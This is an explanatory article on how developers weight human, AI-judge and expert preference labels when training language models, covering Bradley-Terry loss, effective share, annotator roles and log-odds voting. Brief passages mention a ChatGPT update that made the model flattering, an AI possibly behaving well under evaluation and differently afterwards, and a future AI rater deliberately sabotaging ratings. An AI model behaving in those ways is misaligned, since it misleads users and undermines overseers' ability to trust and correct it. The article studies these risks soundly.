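# Weighting Human Input, AI Feedback and Expertise in Training on Human Values

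## How human and AI judgements enter training, and what a weight changes

Late in training, companies shape the behaviour of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by showing them which answers are better than others. These judgements come from paid crowd workers, specialists, ordinary users and, increasingly, other AI models. A value signal is any such judgement about which behaviour is better. A human label is a value signal from a person, and an AI label is one from a model. An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person.

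*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30, and an example that AI models both write and label costs about one cent. A developer who spends similar sums on each gets around a hundred AI labels for every human one, and has to decide how much each should count. One proposal is to count human judgements for more than AI judgements, and to count each source in proportion to its expertise, meaning the knowledge, skill or experience that makes it more reliable on a given kind of question. Developers usually do this with a weight, a number that multiplies a source's labels when training combines them. A weight's effect can be much smaller than its size suggests because of how training uses labels.

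### From a choice to a training signal

Most labels record a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The chosen answer need not be good, or even correct, because the label records only that it was preferred to the other. Some developers have asked for more detail. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes early work at Anthropic in which people marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, though training still used only which answer they preferred.

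To learn from choices, a model needs a formula that links them to scores. The standard one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden score r. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, because only the gaps between scores matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a score therefore has no meaning on its own.

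A reward model is a model that learns to predict these scores. Developers typically take a language model, remove its output layer and put in one that produces a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising a loss that each label contributes to:

loss for one label = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and close to zero when the chosen answer is already far ahead. After this training the reward model can score answers that no judge has ever seen. The developer lets the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the language model to maximise

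average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the language model may drift far from where it started and exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the objective above has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/τ), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for r gives

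r(y) = τ × log[π(y) / π_start(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives to answer y, and π_start(y) is the starting model's probability for it. The last term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss on the language model itself, and minimising it raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. (Papers on DPO usually write β for τ.) For weighting, the two routes hardly differ. Each label adds one term to a sum, and a weight multiplies that term.

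### Who supplies the labels

When people supply the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became the standard way to finish training a language model after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a "constitution" of written principles. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge makes the comparisons. People still write the principles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that a constitution is itself a product of combining preferences, over principles rather than individual answers.

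Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the proportions of human and AI labels they now use. Lambert calls the exact balance in the latest models unknown, and the companies' documents from 2025 and 2026 do not state it.

Anthropic uses both human and AI judgements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company gives no figures for either. According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by the Stanford research centre CRFM, Anthropic gets human data from internal teams and outside vendors and treats further details as proprietary. Anthropic's October 2026 model summaries mention synthetic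 data, again without a breakdown.

Google gives a different reason for not naming its sources of human data, saying that details would help attackers infer or manipulate the data. Its July 2026 summary for EU regulators (Google, 2026) includes human-preference data among the materials for late-stage training. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* quotes the company on "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably a model.

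OpenAI discloses least about labels. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data from three earlier OpenAI models and data that experienced professionals created, but not preference labels. The short training section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or models do the grading. Academic work can be far more exact. *EnGRICH* (2026), a research project on reward models, uses 60,000 labelled pairs, 12,000 with supervision from human critiques and 48,000 without.

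OpenAI has publicly discussed weights at least once, after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT noticeably flattering. It explained that it trains on several reward signals and that their "relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying that it had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The added signal came from people, so the case counts against any simple rule that more human input is better. OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shift in influence was. But a developer can weaken a signal without changing its weight, because each source added to a mix reduces the others' share.

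### Effective share

A source's effective share is the fraction of the total training signal that it supplies once its weight and its number of labels both count. With H human labels at weight w and A AI labels at weight 1,

human share = wH / (wH + A).

At the prices above, 500 human labels cost $650 and 50,000 AI labels cost about $510, so a roughly even split of the money buys 100 times as many AI labels as human labels.

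| Human weight | Human share of the signal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 90% |

When there are 100 AI labels for every human label, giving each human label a weight of 5 still leaves AI labels with more than 95% of the signal. Equal shares require a weight of A/H, the ratio of AI labels to human labels, which is 100 here. Spending most of a budget on human data can also leave it heavily outnumbered. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a developer who spends 90% of the money on human data and 10% on synthetic data still gets 14.4 synthetic examples for every human one. The two counts become nearly equal only when 99% of the money goes to human data.

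A single disputed pair shows how the human share affects the trained model. If all 500 human labels favour answer A and all 50,000 AI labels favour answer B, minimising the weighted loss sets the predicted probability that A wins equal to the human share. At weight 5 that is 4.8%, which puts A about three points behind B. At weight 100 the two answers tie. The next stage of training magnifies the gap at weight 5. With τ at 1, it cuts A's odds against B to a twentieth of what they were in the starting model, and with τ at 0.5, to a four-hundredth.

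Human labels and AI labels are rarely unanimous, and when the two sides disagree less sharply, a smaller weight can change the outcome. If 80% of human labels favour A and 40% of AI labels do, A overtakes B once the human weight passes about 33. The effect of a weight therefore depends on how many labels each side has and how evenly each side's labels are split.

Halpern and colleagues show more generally that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. A weight therefore acts like extra voters, so giving people a weight of 5 yields the same ranking as counting each human label five times.

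Effective share is only a rough measure of influence, because labels with the same weight can change the reward model by different amounts. A label's effect is proportional to 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the opposite choice. A label that contradicts a three-point lead has about twenty times the effect of one that confirms it. Human labels that repeat what the reward model has already learned from AI labels therefore have very little effect at any weight, and the weight matters mostly where the two sources disagree.

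Some evidence suggests that mixing human and synthetic data is no better value for money than using one source alone. With a budget of $13,000, Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on blends in which 95% to 99% of the money went to human data. On average over repeated runs, the blends did not beat the better of the two pure sources. For one model's summaries, every blend won between 52% and 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. The blends gave neither source extra weight, and an AI judge decided the comparisons. The result bears on quality for a given budget, but it doesn't show whether a well-weighted mixture would track people's values better.

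### Four ways to give a source priority

A developer can favour a source in four ways: by multiplying the loss on its labels, sampling those labels more often, giving the source more votes on each item, or using it as the standard for checking the others.

Sampling human labels more often has nearly the same effect as multiplying their loss. Drawing each human label 100 times as often as an AI label produces the same 50% share on average, but training runs more smoothly. Models train on small batches of labels, and a random batch of 64 from the 50,500 labels contains no human label about half the time. A weight of 100 on the loss therefore makes the human signal absent from some batches and very large in others, whereas frequent sampling spreads it more evenly. Both methods take half of the signal from 500 human choices, so they also amplify the mistakes and quirks in those choices.

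Extra votes work differently, because developers often keep only the winning answer. Banerjee and colleagues had their AI judge compare each pair 32 times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and turned the majority verdict into a single label. The repetition made the label more stable, but the label did not count 32 times in training, and the votes were not independent because one model cast them all. Under majority voting, giving a person extra votes matters only if there are enough of them to change the result. Suppose five AI judges split four to one against the answer that a person prefers. If the person has one or two votes, nothing changes, while three votes produce a tie and four flip the label. Strong AI majorities therefore remove human dissent entirely on some items, whereas a weighted loss would have preserved some of its influence.

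Using human labels as the standard can give people a great deal of control even when those labels make up hardly any of the loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators follow a strict protocol to produce "gold" labels, and language models, guided by human preferences, produce a much cheaper "silver" set. The reward model is trained on the silver labels. The developers use the gold labels to choose which version of the model to keep and to find its errors, then look for new examples that resemble those errors. Later, a second reward model trained only on verified human data helps filter a far larger pool without more human work. The formula for effective share would put the human contribution to the silver-trained model near zero, which understates it. Statistical methods that use a small human sample to correct the bias of many AI labels also treat human judgement as the standard.

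### Questions with a right answer, and questions of value

All of this arithmetic is the same whatever the labels are about, which is a problem for anyone choosing a weight. Some questions have a right answer, such as what a sum comes to or whether every sentence in a poem starts with the letter g. Lambert notes that developers can often build preference labels for such tasks from automatic checks, with no judge. Other questions depend on what people value, such as how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that their business plan is weak.

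Suppose that 60% of labels favour one answer and 40% the other. On a factual question, the minority is probably mistaken. More labels help to settle the matter if errors are independent and judges are right more often than not. A source's weight is then a claim about its reliability, meaning how often its labels match the right answer. A developer can test that claim with gold questions, whose answers are already known, or estimate reliability from patterns of agreement among contributors. On the question about bluntness, the 40% may not be mistaken at all. More labels measure the split more precisely without proving anyone wrong, and the choice of weights is a decision about whose preferences should prevail. Halpern and colleagues object that the standard method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth, even when they reflect real differences in values. The Bradley-Terry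 loss is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from training which kind of disagreement has been averaged away.

Many labels mix judgements of fact and taste. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on language models, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. They preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that politics changes and it is wise to check a recent source, over one that named Jacob Zuma. The name is a matter of fact, but whether the reminder is careful or tiresome is a matter of taste. The person endorsed both with a single click, so giving their labels more weight because they know the facts would also give more weight to their taste in reminders.

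## Arguments for giving human judgements priority

The main argument for giving human judgements priority is that, on questions of value, the labels are about people's own values. People are therefore more than just one of several sources of labels.

Giving human judgements priority can mean weighting human labels more heavily, letting humans veto AI labels, or using human judgement as the standard for checking AI judges. The usual arguments support these to very different degrees, and they support heavier weighting the least.

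### The argument from source

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, put the argument briefly in a December 2024 post about combining human and AI oversight. Human values, they wrote, mark out a set of cases in which people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. They did not set out premises, but the reasoning seems to be this:

- Premise 1: On questions of value, training aims at what people value.
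- Premise 2: People are the source of information about what people value.
- Premise 3: An AI judge can only predict what people value, using what people have said and done.
- Premise 4: When a source conflicts with a prediction of that source, the source should prevail.
- Conclusion: When human and AI judgements conflict on a question of value, the human judgement should prevail.

Premise 1 does not support human labels on questions of fact, and it can also be challenged on moral questions. Most people now think that societies that accepted slavery were wrong about it. Anyone who believes a whole society can be wrong may want training to aim at what is right instead of what people value.

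Premise 2 is true by definition if it means that only values people hold count as human values, but false if it means that people always report their values correctly when asked. A diner's hunger depends only on the diner, yet diners can misjudge it and order too much. This matters for premise 4 because the human input weighed against an AI label in training is usually a single click, which is only a report of the person's values and may be mistaken.

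Charlie Steiner pointed to this gap in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss each other's work. He argued that people give different answers in different contexts, and that turning those answers into good decisions can take sophisticated interpretation. People sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them, and may even prefer the verdict of another process, such as an AI. If people were always accurate about their values, both the answer and its rejection would have to be correct.

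Bridgers and colleagues largely accepted the point. They conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and restated their claim to say that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to elicit. Steiner agreed with the restated claim, but the two sides still disagreed about how to deal with the difficulty. The DeepMind team wanted better human input, from people of varied cultural backgrounds who have time to deliberate and incentives to reflect. In their example, a trained group answers a series of questions, an AI turns the answers into a draft constitution and shows how it would apply, and the group criticises the draft. The AI can challenge criticisms that contradict each other.

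Steiner thought this plan was doomed. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on what they have recently read and how the arguments were framed. Some people may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He would prefer AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency. He is probably right that no single setting brings out people's "accurate" answers. But making a notion robust means smoothing over some inconsistencies and preserving others, and deciding which to preserve is a value judgement.

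His second objection concerns premise 3. A committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its decision. The AI could then use the predicted verdict as feedback, and if the prediction is accurate, the committee would never need to meet. Steiner added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

The team answered that someone has to check whether the AI's prediction is accurate, which takes some kind of human input. This check has to be repeated because values change. They also worried that an AI might behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards, and that its predictions might paternalistically override people who disagree with them. But they granted that human input could become much more limited once an evaluation had shown the AI to be accurate.

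That concession is large. Suppose an AI judge matches a human panel in 95% of 400 randomly chosen cases. Its true rate of agreement on cases of that kind is then very likely between about 93% and 97%, whether it goes on to label ten thousand answers or ten million. People would supply a tiny fraction of the labels but all of the evidence that the rest are good. The reply to Steiner therefore supports using human judgement as the standard for measuring AI labels, but it offers little reason to multiply human labels by five or ten in the training data.

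Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), from the same group, take a similar view in a later paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*. They expect that even if AI raters did all the rating, people would still help to train and evaluate those raters and would write the rules they follow. They also say that people are by definition more accurate in cases defined by human "preferences", where the post had said "values". The new wording is easier to defend, since people seem to know what they prefer now better than what they value overall. But it covers less, because what someone prefers in the moment may be a poor guide to what they value.

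### How steady human labels are

Steiner offered no data on inconsistency, but there is now a fair amount. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They used PRISM and a second public collection, PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted two scores from the same person as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

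In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning responses from someone who has no real preference but has to enter something. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 32% as preferences that people construct on the spot. In one case, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

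These percentages describe only cases that the researchers picked out for being inconsistent, so they do not show that most labels are empty. The PluriHarms figure should also be read with caution, because all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

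Averaging would not remove the problem in PluriHarms, because the errors did not point in random directions. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who gave consistent raters more weight would also be adopting a stricter view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this weighting would produce better models.

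Kidney allocation is a cleaner test because every case involves real considerations. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On contested pairs, they did so 10% to 18% of the time across both experiments.

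Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and found departures of 6% to 20%, with more on harder trade-offs. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning from session to session and consider fewer features of each patient. Others seemed to vary at random. The researchers argue that training should follow changes of mind that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but a record of choices does not show what caused a change.

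There is less evidence for everyday chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight.

It is possible to work out roughly what 68% implies. Suppose that each person has a settled preference and that each click matches it with probability p, independently of the other clicks. Two clicks then agree with probability

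p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so one click in five misreports the person's settled preference. An AI judge that predicted settled preferences with 85% accuracy would be more accurate than a single click. This advantage would be hard to detect by testing the judge against fresh clicks, because the two would agree only 71% of the time (if their errors are independent), and even a perfect predictor would agree with only 80% of clicks. Asking the person three times and taking the majority answer would raise human accuracy to about 90%.

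These numbers are rough, and they assume people have settled preferences, which isn't true of non-attitudes. They still weaken premise 4 when the "source" is one quick click, because giving such clicks more weight amplifies their noise along with their content. The problem also affects AI judges, since developers train and test them on human labels. The 85% in the example is a rate of agreement with what people settle on, so developers need people to establish it. The better response to unstable labels is probably to collect fewer human judgements with more care, and to use them to check everything else.

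### What annotators are for

How much an inconsistent label matters depends on why the developer wanted the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators, the people who supply labels, can play. Developers rarely say which role they intend.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for a model's designers and judge new cases as the designers would. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with the researchers. This role gives people in general no priority. The designers can overrule any annotator, and if an AI judge imitates the designers better than crowd workers do, they have good reason to use it instead.

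When annotators' judgements are used as evidence, they provide information about something independent of the designers. If that is a fact, the most reliable judge should count most, whether human or not. If it is the views of a community, for example on which words are offensive, the human labels are a sample of those views, and the developer also wants to know how much opinions vary. An AI judge can predict the community's views, but its predictions have to be tested against a fresh sample of people.

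In the role of authority, annotators are entitled to decide. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it mistaken, much as an election result binds people who voted the other way. This offers a different answer to Steiner's predicted committee. If a panel has authority, a prediction of its decision cannot replace the decision, just as votes still decide who takes office when a forecast has called every seat correctly.

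A lone crowd worker, however, has no claim to decide how a chatbot treats millions of strangers' private information, because nobody elected the worker and the strangers did not consent. Coyne argues that a group can acquire some authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population, since it can then act as a "mini-legislature" for everyone else. He draws on philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. The designers must also agree to be bound by the group, because they control the training.

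Coyne does not rank human labels against AI labels. The last column below is an inference from his account.

| Role of annotators | Whom to recruit | How to check their labels | What human priority amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Compare with the designers' answers | The designers can overrule anyone |
| Evidence about facts | Those with relevant knowledge | Look for agreement among judges | None for being human |
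| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | Not by agreement, since people really do differ | The standard for AI predictions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Neither by agreement nor by the designers' answers | The final say |

Combining the roles carelessly can defeat the purpose. If a company recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its staff, it destroys the independence that gave the panel its standing. Coyne warns that such a company may appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are selected at random.

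Weighting is also a poor way to give a human panel authority. When AI labels far outnumber the panel's, even a heavily weighted panel may supply too small a share of the training signal to decide anything. To have authority, the panel would need most of the signal on the questions assigned to it, a veto, or control over the principles that AI judges apply.

Authority is also a weak reason to give priority to the human labels that companies already have. Coyne notes that representative collections are scarce because annotation is expensive and developers rely heavily on crowd workers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with public deliberation about values, but neither has fully built the results into its models. Its evidence on this is from 2023 and 2024, so practice may have changed.

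### The case for relying on AI judges

People could have full control over the principles without supplying any labels. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. If people write the principles and AI judges apply them, the argument from source is arguably satisfied. The job of applying them then goes to whoever does it best, and AI judges are much cheaper than human ones.

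AI models may also follow written rules more faithfully than people do. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco AI Defense gave human annotators and AI models the same long rulebooks for spotting harmful conversations. The harassment rulebook runs to over 300 lines. On non-violent crime, a broad category covering both copyright infringement and drug manufacture, three people did not all agree on the label for 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models from different companies. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (23 for people, 14 for models) and harassment (43 for people, 38 for models).

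Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where the human and AI majorities differed and found that people had often relied on intuition. For example, annotators flagged a death threat with no identifiable target, although the rulebook required one. They also tended to assign a conversation only one category when several applied. Better training might help, but the rules change often, and a model can read the latest version for every conversation.

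This is strong evidence that AI judges can follow detailed rules consistently. It is less clear that they follow the rules correctly, since models may agree because they share a bias. The researchers also refined the rulebooks by fixing passages that models interpreted differently, so the rulebooks may suit models better than people. But for non-violent crime, the models' labels were closest to the human labels when the models read the full rulebook, which suggests that the extra consistency did not move the labels away from what people meant.

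Cases that the rules don't settle are a harder problem. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times on real ChatGPT conversations, and a hand-checked sample showed that most of these cases were ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the same document. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document did not specify. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the risk that a model forced to give a verdict in such cases will make the value judgement itself, while the result appears to follow from the rubric. The argument from source is strongest here, because nobody has yet said what people want.

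So there is a good case for having AI judges supply most of the labels wherever people have settled the rule. *Judge AI* (2026) similarly argues for limiting AI in courts to cases where rules apply mechanically and society supports applying them that way. Human judges would review the results, which amounts to a veto.

A veto has little effect if reviewers approve nearly everything, which may happen when they see the AI's verdict first. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who verify and correct machine judgements tend to anchor on them. It recommends that experts state their criteria before any AI makes a suggestion, and that AI then help word those criteria and apply them at scale.

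The best argument for a human veto is that a model's values may have flaws that nobody has noticed, which is why Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgement for now. This argument holds even if people are not the source of values and are not right more often than models. Jain and colleagues add that a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. People can do that too, but societies have long experience of guarding against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the use of one model to oversee another "alignment by proxy", since developers then have two models to align and less insight into what either is doing. These arguments support keeping people able to stop and reverse a bad result, but they have no bearing on how much an ordinary human label should count.

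### Three test cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent how much paracetamol to give a child. The right dose depends on the child's weight and on how the drug works, and no survey of parents could change it. The argument from source therefore fails at premise 1, and a representative panel has no authority over pharmacology. All that matters is how reliably a rater identifies the established dose, and Jain and colleagues found an AI rater more accurate overall than crowd workers at checking factual claims. A pharmacist's label might deserve more weight, but because of the pharmacist's training, not because the pharmacist is human. Giving the pharmacist a veto might also be sensible, since an overdose can kill and a second, independent check catches some errors that the first misses.

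Suppose a user gives the name and last employer of an old friend and asks the chatbot to find out where the friend lives. In one answer, the chatbot searches public records and names a street. In the other, it offers to help the user write a message for mutual acquaintances to pass on. No fact settles how much of one person's privacy to give up to help another, so premise 1 holds. But a crowd worker's click is a weak guide here, because the choice resembles the contested kidney cases, in which people contradicted themselves most, and because an annotator who imagines being the user may never consider the friend's interests.

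A representative panel would do better than multiplying the crowd workers' clicks by ten, because it would include both people who would love to be found and people who are hiding from a violent former partner. Coyne would let designers' own preferences settle matters of style, such as how excited a chatbot sounds, but designers have no right to give away a stranger's address. The panel could decide that the chatbot may help with a message but must not reveal an address. AI judges could then apply that rule to any number of conversations and be checked against fresh panel judgements. The panel should also be able to veto the rule if it works badly in practice.

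Giving human judgements priority is most awkward when a comparison mixes facts and values. Suppose a user writes that a flatmate had a seizure last month, still drives, and has asked the user to keep it quiet. The user asks whether to tell the licensing authority. Answer A states the law on driving after a seizure correctly and urges the user to report it. Answer B gets the law wrong but suggests talking to the flatmate first. An annotator who prefers B for its tact also rewards its legal error. Giving that label more weight increases the error's influence, and a veto lets the annotator reject the correct statement of the law along with the unwelcome advice.

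Coyne proposes splitting the task, so that whoever is most reliable checks the law and a representative panel considers when a danger to others outweighs a confidence. The developer must still decide how heavily a legal error should count against good advice when no available answer is both legally correct and good advice. Coyne acknowledges this difficulty and replies that the same three roles apply to it, so someone has to decide whether the designers or the public should set that weight. The panel should also receive the facts before it votes. A member who learns how likely a second seizure is may change their mind about reporting the flatmate, and Keswani and colleagues would want training to follow such a change.

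## Weights based on accuracy and independence

When a question has a right answer, such as how much paracetamol to give a child, a source's weight should depend on how often it is right and whether it makes the same mistakes as the other sources. If every source makes its mistakes independently, an exact formula gives the best weights. AI judges share many of their mistakes, so a developer who applies the formula to them without correcting for this will give them far too much influence.

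### The log-odds rule

Results of this kind go back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied majority votes on two-way questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his premises as simple forms of competence and independence. Condorcet's voters all count equally. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should decide when its members differ in ability. The answer needs six assumptions:

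- Exactly one of the two answers is right.
- Before anyone votes, each answer is equally likely to be the right one.
- Each source is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is right.
- Sources make mistakes independently, so learning that one is wrong gives no information about whether another is.
- Choosing A when B is right is as bad as choosing B when A is right.
- Everyone wants the group to find the right answer and votes honestly.

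Suppose some sources vote for A and the rest vote for B. If A is right, the probability of exactly these votes is p for each source that chose A and 1 − p for each source that chose B, all multiplied together. If B is right, p and 1 − p swap places. Since A and B were equally likely at the start, dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that A is right:

odds of A = (product of p/(1 − p) over A's voters) / (product of p/(1 − p) over B's voters).

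Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log odds of A = (sum of w over A's voters) − (sum of w over B's voters), where w = log(p/(1 − p)).

A is the more likely answer whenever this is above zero. No rule can do better than always picking the more likely answer, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each source's weight, w, is the logarithm of its odds of being right.

Developers can easily drop the assumption of equal starting odds. If A is the right answer to 70% of questions of some type, the developer adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to A's side before counting votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) note in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that developers can estimate such odds from data, and they regard independence as the truly restrictive assumption.

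| Chance of being right | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A source that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other answer. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% more than doubles the weight. Weights in direct proportion to accuracy would instead give a source that guesses at random more than half the weight of a 90% accurate expert.

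The formula changes slightly when there are more than two possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives a weighted vote for K possible answers, assuming that a mistaken source is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. A source with accuracy p gets a weight of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). A source that is right 40% of the time therefore gets a negative weight on a two-way question but a weight of 0.69 on a four-way question.

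### An expert against three AI judges

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and votes for A, while three AI judges, each right 80% of the time, vote for B. The expert's weight is 2.20 and each AI judge's is 1.39. If their mistakes are independent, the AI judges have a combined weight of 4.16, so B should win. The odds in favour of B are 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. Two AI judges would also outvote the expert, with a combined weight of 2.77.

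The expert is still very useful. When the AI judges split two to one, their weighted votes differ by only 1.39, so the expert's vote decides. The expert alone gets 90% of questions right and a majority of the three AI judges gets 89.6%, but the weighted vote of all four gets 94.4%.

If the expert is replaced by an ordinary annotator who is right 70% of the time, the annotator's weight is 0.85, less than that of a single AI judge. Accuracy alone is therefore no reason to prefer a label because it came from a human. With only two sources, the rule follows the more accurate one, so this annotator could never change an AI judge's verdict. Three such annotators could change it if all three disagreed with it. If all the mistakes were independent, adding the three would raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%, even though each gets less weight than the AI judge.

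Berend and Kontorovich show that a group's chance of a wrong decision falls roughly exponentially with the sum of (p − ½) × w over its sources. This term is 0.88 for the expert, 0.42 for an AI judge and 0.17 for the annotator, so one expert adds about as much as two AI judges or five annotators. These calculations assume that p is known. If a developer has only a few test answers from each source, Berend and Kontorovich suggest the cautious weight p − ½, because the log-odds formula gives infinite weight to a source that has been right three times out of three.

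The rule picks a winner, but multiplying each label's loss by w during training also sets how confident the reward model becomes. In the example with the expert and three AI judges, the weighted loss pushes the predicted probability of B towards 65%, B's share of the total weight, although the votes justify 88%. The trained model will still favour B, but with too little confidence. A developer can avoid this by calculating the 88% first and training the reward model towards it.

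### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose that the three AI judges are copies of one model and always vote the same way. Their weights still sum to 4.16, but the second and third votes add no information to the first. The correct total is 1.39, so the expert's vote should prevail.

Most panels of AI judges lie somewhere between independence and copying. To find out where, a developer can mark each item 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if right, then calculate the correlation r between two judges' marks. If r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated, and if r is 1, they get exactly the same items wrong.

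*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* gives the variance of the share of judges who are right on an item. For n judges with the same accuracy p, this 2026 paper has

variance = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

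n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.4, a thousand judges provide no more information than two and a half independent ones.

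Adding judges also eventually stops improving accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models judges whose answers depend partly on a shared hidden factor and proves that the majority's error does not fall to zero as judges are added. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives an error rate of about 12% for the majority, even with unlimited judges.

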